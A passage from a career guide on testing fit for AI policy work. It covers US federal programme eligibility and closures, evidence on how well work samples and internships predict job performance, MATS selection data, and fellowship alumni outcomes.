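Citizenship rules can exclude people from these programs, and from the jobs they want afterward, however well the work suits them. Future Leaders takes only US citizens. Semester of Service admits some international students, but the Department of Labor's posting also required three years of US residence. A foreign student could do well in a remote IAPS fellowship and still be ineligible for most federal jobs. Non-citizens should check who can hold the job they want before spending three months testing for it. GovAI's London fellowship, which sponsors visas, may be more useful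 to them.

Congressional and campaign jobs associate people with a party. That isn't a drawback for those who would only ever work for one side, but for anyone undecided, a ten-week internship with a senator can be harder to undo than a year's lease, because it stays on their résumé. Undecided people might start instead at an agency, with the National Academies or in GovAI's Washington fellowship, which recruits across party lines.

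### Which federal routes still run

Older career guides often recommend the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which brought people with advanced degrees into government. An executive order in the Federal Register (2025) required the Office of Personnel Management to end it promptly. By March 2025, agencies had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025). Ending the programme removed one reason to get a policy master's.

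It is less clear whether the Virtual Student Federal Service is still running. It offered US citizens unpaid remote internships of about ten hours a week for an academic year. Fresno State's *Virtual Student Federal Service Internships* lists an application deadline of February 29, so the dates are probably from 2024. Students should ask the State Department about another round before planning on one.

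Semester of Service now offers some of the same opportunities. OPM launched it in December 2025 and initially aimed to take 200 students for technology internships, according to Nextgov's *Trump's cuts to the civil service undermine new tech internship push* (2026). Michelle Amante of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, doubted that the government would recruit people easily after cutting so many jobs.

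Pathways, the paid internship program that can lead to a permanent job, was still running in 2026. In May, the State Department posted openings on USAJOBS (2026) that would close after a week or 100 applications, whichever came first. Its Semester of Service project for spring 2027 had a limit of 50. It helps to have a résumé and transcript ready before the posting appears.

Federal offers have also become less dependable. The Cavalier Daily's *Students have federal internship offers rescinded due to hiring freeze* (2025) reported that several University of Virginia students lost their summer placements at short notice. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in 2026 the federal cybersecurity agency cancelled paid summer internships planned for 100 students because its parent department had shut down. A student with a federal offer should keep a backup outside government and avoid paying for housing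 they can't cancel.

The government is still trying to hire young people, with a goal that at least a third of external hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). US Tech Force, a two-year programme, had brought in about 500 engineers by November (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). It offers engineers a way into government, but two years is a long trial, and building software for an agency differs from working on its policies.

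### After a bad placement

Someone who has had a miserable summer in a senator's office should work out why before concluding that policy isn't for them. If their supervisor never returned drafts, the problem was the supervisor, and the intern has learned little about their own writing. If the whole office was short of staff and frightened of the senator, another senator's office might be fine. An intern who was bored by ten weeks on farm subsidies may only have disliked the topic.

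Much of congressional work involves being interrupted every few minutes and covering five subjects a day. An intern who disliked working that way, even with a decent boss and a topic they cared about, has good reason to look at think tanks or agencies instead.

Interns in other offices can help show whether the problem is the job or the office. If they describe the same interruptions and enjoy them, the interruptions come with the job and the dislike is useful evidence about fit. If their supervisors gave them feedback and interesting work, the problem was probably the office. The details are harder to recall by October, so it helps to compare notes during the summer and write a few lines each week about what was good and bad.

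The same check applies to a summer that went well, because a funny, generous boss can make almost any work pleasant for ten weeks. Either way, two or three conversations with people who do the same job elsewhere take far less time than a second internship.

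## How well short experiences predict fit

Nobody has measured how well a weekend memo or a summer internship predicts success in AI policy. But psychologists have spent about a century comparing people's scores on employers' tests with how they later did at work, and the results give a rough idea of how well a good short test can predict performance. They usually report a test's validity, the correlation between scores and later job performance, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction).

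### What employers' tests predict

For two decades, the standard figures for how well hiring methods predict job performance came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. It gave the highest validity, 0.54, to work sample tests, in which candidates do a graded task that imitates the job. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) draw on their 2022 re-analysis to argue that this figure and most of the others were too high.

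The problem was a correction for range restriction. Suppose a think tank hires only people who write excellent memos. Its staff will get similar scores on a memo test, so the scores will barely predict who does best there, even if writing matters a great deal. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between test scores and performance upwards to estimate what it would be across all applicants.

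Earlier meta-analyses took the size of that adjustment from studies that tested applicants, then applied it to every study. But in about 80% of the studies, the test-takers already had the job, and their employers had usually chosen them on grounds other than the test. Their scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores would, so they need little adjustment. Sackett and colleagues made no adjustment where they had no sound basis for estimating its size.

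The last column of the table converts each revised figure into the chance that someone who scores in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the job.

| Test | Validity, 1998 | Validity, revised | Chance of being in the top half on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (set questions, scored answers) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
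| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

These are averages, and validity varies widely around some of them. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of the estimated distribution runs from 0.18 to 0.66. The same range for work samples is narrower, from 0.21 to about 0.45.

The researchers Oh, Le and Roth object that range restriction can matter among existing staff too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the employer used something very similar to the test under study to hire one applicant in ten or fewer. They think few of the studies meet that condition.

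80,000 Hours prints the revised figures in its career guide and calls all of the tests "pretty bad". It says they only predict performance over the next couple of years, and that employers still get many hires wrong. One headhunting firm found that about 40% of senior hires were gone within 18 months. 80,000 Hours concludes that people shouldn't trust their gut, which it compares to an unstructured interview. Because structured interviews and work samples did comparatively well, it advises people to question practitioners and try the work.

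That is sensible advice, but the figures don't fully apply to tests that people set and grade themselves. An employer can base a work sample on a careful study of the job, give every candidate the same task and mark it to a fixed standard. The engineer in Ohio who writes a memo about data centres chooses the question and the deadline, then gets feedback from two or three practitioners who may be too polite to say the memo is bad. Sackett and colleagues also say that work samples don't suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after starting, and many people testing their fit for policy want such jobs.

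Effort also differs. Most people try hard on a short exercise, but how well they do in a job depends partly on how hard they work on an ordinary day in their second year.

However, people who apply for a job have already decided that they might be good at it, and 80,000 Hours notes that this weakens the correlations. A test might separate people better in a more mixed group of beginners. Even so, 0.33 is probably optimistic for a memo that someone sets themselves.

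### What a validity of 0.33 means

A validity of 0.33 means that test scores account for about 11% of the variation in job performance. The chances in the table are easier to interpret. They show how likely someone who scores in the top half on the test is to perform in the top half on the job. If scores and performance are both normally distributed with correlation r, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.33 it is about 61%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. So about 39% of the people who score below average on the test would do better than average in the job.

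Extreme results are more informative. Someone who scores at the 90th percentile has about a 67% chance of being in the top half on the job, and someone at the 10th percentile has about a 33% chance.

Taking several tests also helps, if they differ. Three tests that each have a validity of 0.33 and correlate 0.3 with one another have a combined validity of 3 × 0.33 / √(3 + 6 × 0.3), or about 0.45. That raises the chance from 61% to about 65%. If the three tests correlated 0.8, the combined validity would be only 0.35, hardly better than taking one. Someone should therefore learn more from a memo, a mock hearing and a week of shadowing than from three memos. Even an unlimited number of tests that correlated 0.3 would raise the validity only to 0.60 and the chance to 71%.

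### When a weak test is worth taking

A test this weak can still be worth paying for. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone has a 50% chance of being well suited to policy work. A degree will cost them $100,000 if it is a mistake and bring a gain of G if it isn't, where G includes extra pay and whatever value they place on the work. They can take a $2,000 test that is right 60.7% of the time.

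If they skip the test and enrol, their expected gain is 0.5G − $50,000. If they skip both, it is zero. If they take the test and enrol only after a good result, they have a 30.35% chance of enrolling and being well suited, and a 19.65% chance of enrolling and not being well suited. Their expected gain is then 0.3035G − $19,650 − $2,000.

A weak test helps most when the choice is close. Following this one beats both enrolling regardless of the result and not enrolling only if G is between about $71,000 and $144,000. At $100,000, where the decision would otherwise be a toss-up, the test is worth about $8,700 after its cost. At $300,000, following it is about $30,600 worse than simply enrolling, because it screens out 39% of the people who would have done well. At $50,000, enrolling isn't worthwhile even after a good result.

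Three different tests costing $2,000 in total would widen the range to about $60,000 to $174,000, which is one reason to prefer several inexpensive tests to one expensive one.

The example treats every result as a pass or a fail, but people can also consider how badly a test went. After a score at the 10th percentile, enrolling makes sense only if G is above about $206,000. Someone who puts G at $180,000 would therefore still enroll after a slightly disappointing memo, but not after one that scored at the 10th percentile.

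### Evidence from a research fellowship

MATS, an AI safety research fellowship with a policy track, provides some evidence from closer to the field. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis dated May 10, uses application data from several cohorts and compares some of it with mentors' later ratings of fellows. It is limited evidence on its own because it is unsigned, it isn't on MATS's website, though its applicant records presumably came from MATS, and some of its written conclusions contradict its tables.

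Its best-supported finding is about a coding test. In three successive cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among the fellows, the MATS coding analysis found correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings of only −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Each correlation is based on 57 to 71 people, so it could easily be off by 0.2.

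Coding ability may still matter. The selection process had already favoured good coders, so fellows' scores covered a narrower range, which could hide a real relation between coding ability and later performance. Anyone who got in with a poor coding score probably had some other strength, which would hide it further. The ratings are also crude, because mentors' scores for four separate qualities mostly reflect one overall impression. Still, a test that strongly predicts who gets in may predict very little about how well they do afterwards.

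The policy writing test looks no better, though the evidence is thinner. Of the 82 applicants who took it, mentors put 16 on their ranked lists for places. Those 16 and the other 66 had the same average score, 3.2, according to the MATS work-test analysis. A ranked applicant outscored an unranked one about 53% of the time, but the MATS policy analysis gives a margin of error from 38% to 69%. The comparison also covers only selection, so it can't show whether good writers did better policy research. In a wider group of 423 policy applicants, a language model scored application materials for research skills, and those scores did better, at 79%. The 53% and 79% figures aren't directly comparable because applicants took the writing test only after passing earlier rounds.

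All the application information combined explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in the three cohorts, according to the MATS ratings analysis. Those figures are probably too high, because the analysis tested its formula on the same few dozen people used to fit it. Some of the remaining variation will have depended on the project and on how well a fellow got on with their mentor.

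Experienced people also misjudge beginners. In LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), an anonymous senior researcher rated 60 junior people they had met on a ten-point scale, once for how promising each person seemed at first and once for how promising they seemed now. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large when most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, so the true errors may have been larger.

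Longer trials don't remove the problem. Beth Barnes, who has hired researchers after extended work trials, told LawrenceC that most of those decisions still felt very uncertain. How fast someone will improve is usually what matters, but that is hard to see in a trial, and people's results depended heavily on factors such as whether they worked from the office and how much attention Barnes gave them. Barnes had also decided that technical research was a poor fit after spending most of a research internship stuck on a bug, but went on to lead a project evaluating AI models. These were technical jobs, but an intern in a neglectful Senate office could make the same mistake.

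### What alumni figures leave out

Fellowships often advertise where their alumni end up. According to Horizon's recruitment text, shared by Binghamton University, over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. That is encouraging for someone who wants such a job and has an offer from Horizon, but it is poor evidence that the fellowship helps people discover whether policy suits them.

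Horizon picks its fellows from people who want to work in policy, and many of them might have found policy jobs anyway. It also introduces them to employers. If the fellowship revealed poor fit, some fellows would leave policy, so a very high placement rate could mean that the fellowship changes few fellows' minds about policy work. It could equally mean that Horizon chooses people who suit the work, and the placement rate alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

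Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examines the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including GovAI and IAPS. It found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship and 11.1% had done one afterwards. A second fellowship might mean that someone loved the first, was still undecided, or couldn't find a job.

Clay also estimates that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, but calls this a rough figure. He could count only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to list it. If all the uncounted alumni had left, which is surely too pessimistic, the true share would be between 27% and 40%.

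Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) audited 17 programmes, including Horizon, and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up the people it rejected. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, since the two groups should be similar. Programmes already have the application scores, and public profiles would show where many of the applicants work now.

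In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) did something similar for four American public service fellowships, including the now-closed Presidential Management Fellows Program. They used the career histories of 2,141 people to compare fellows with finalists who hadn't taken part. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job. The gap shrank over time but lasted at least eight years. Finalists more often went into universities, professional services or other private companies, though 57% of them also worked in government at some point.

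This is fairly strong evidence that fellowships change careers, but much weaker evidence that they reveal fit, because the researchers couldn't identify why fellows stayed. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos suggested that slow, confusing hiring keeps many people out of government jobs, and that fellowships offer an easier way in. If so, some of the finalists who ended up elsewhere would have been a good fit for government.

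The MATS cross-cohort analysis found that the 123 alumni surveyed also attributed the program's effect on their careers more often to connections and a stronger résumé than to new skills. The survey was voluntary, and according to the MATS alumni analysis, successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer.

### Enjoyment and staying

Hiring research mostly measures performance, so it doesn't show whether someone would like the work. Studies of enjoyment often test whether people are happier in jobs that match their interests. The relation is weaker than most people would guess. 80,000 Hours' *How important is fitting in at work?* (2013) cites a 2005 meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.16 between interest match and job satisfaction. By the same formula as before, someone whose interests match their job better than average has about a 55% chance of being more satisfied than average.

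Fickman's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction* describes a later review of 65 years of research, which also found a weaker link between interest and satisfaction than people expect. Supervisors, colleagues and pay matter too. Fascination with AI is therefore only a mild reason to expect to enjoy working on it in a congressional office.

Interest match seems to predict performance better. *Interest congruence and performance*, a meta-analysis of 92 studies, found a correlation of 0.32, although Sackett and colleagues give a lower average of 0.24, with wide variation between studies. The results on satisfaction may be weak because researchers have measured misfit too crudely. *Misfit matters* points out that earlier studies rarely separated jobs that offer too little of what interests someone from jobs that offer too much of it. Someone who likes occasional public speaking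 might be equally unhappy with none and with five panels a week.

Asking about the job itself may help more than matching interests. Researchers have run experiments on realistic job previews, in which an employer tells candidates about the bad parts of a job as well as the good ones, in a meeting, brochure or video. A frank conversation with a congressional staffer is similar. Graef (2020), in *Umbrella summary*, reviewed four meta-analyses that drew on many field experiments in which researchers randomly chose who saw a preview. Previews lowered people's expectations and made their roles clearer, but had only very modest effects on how long they stayed and how well they worked. Previews lasting more than an hour worked slightly better than shorter ones.

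The most recent meta-analysis in Graef's review suggests that previews help because they make the employer seem honest, a benefit that wouldn't carry over to someone who hears about the job from a stranger at another organisation. The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that previews work by putting off people who would have hated the job. Previews reduced departures slightly more when employers gave them after hiring, when it was too late to withdraw an application. Phillips's *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (1998), a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that candidates who got a preview were less likely to drop out of the hiring process.

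An internship gives people far more information than an hour's preview, including how they feel after a bad week, so it probably predicts enjoyment better. But no study appears to have followed AI policy interns over time, so nobody knows how much better. Such a study would have to ask interns at the end of the summer how much they had enjoyed the work and how well they thought they had done, then follow up with all of them five years later, including those who had left policy.
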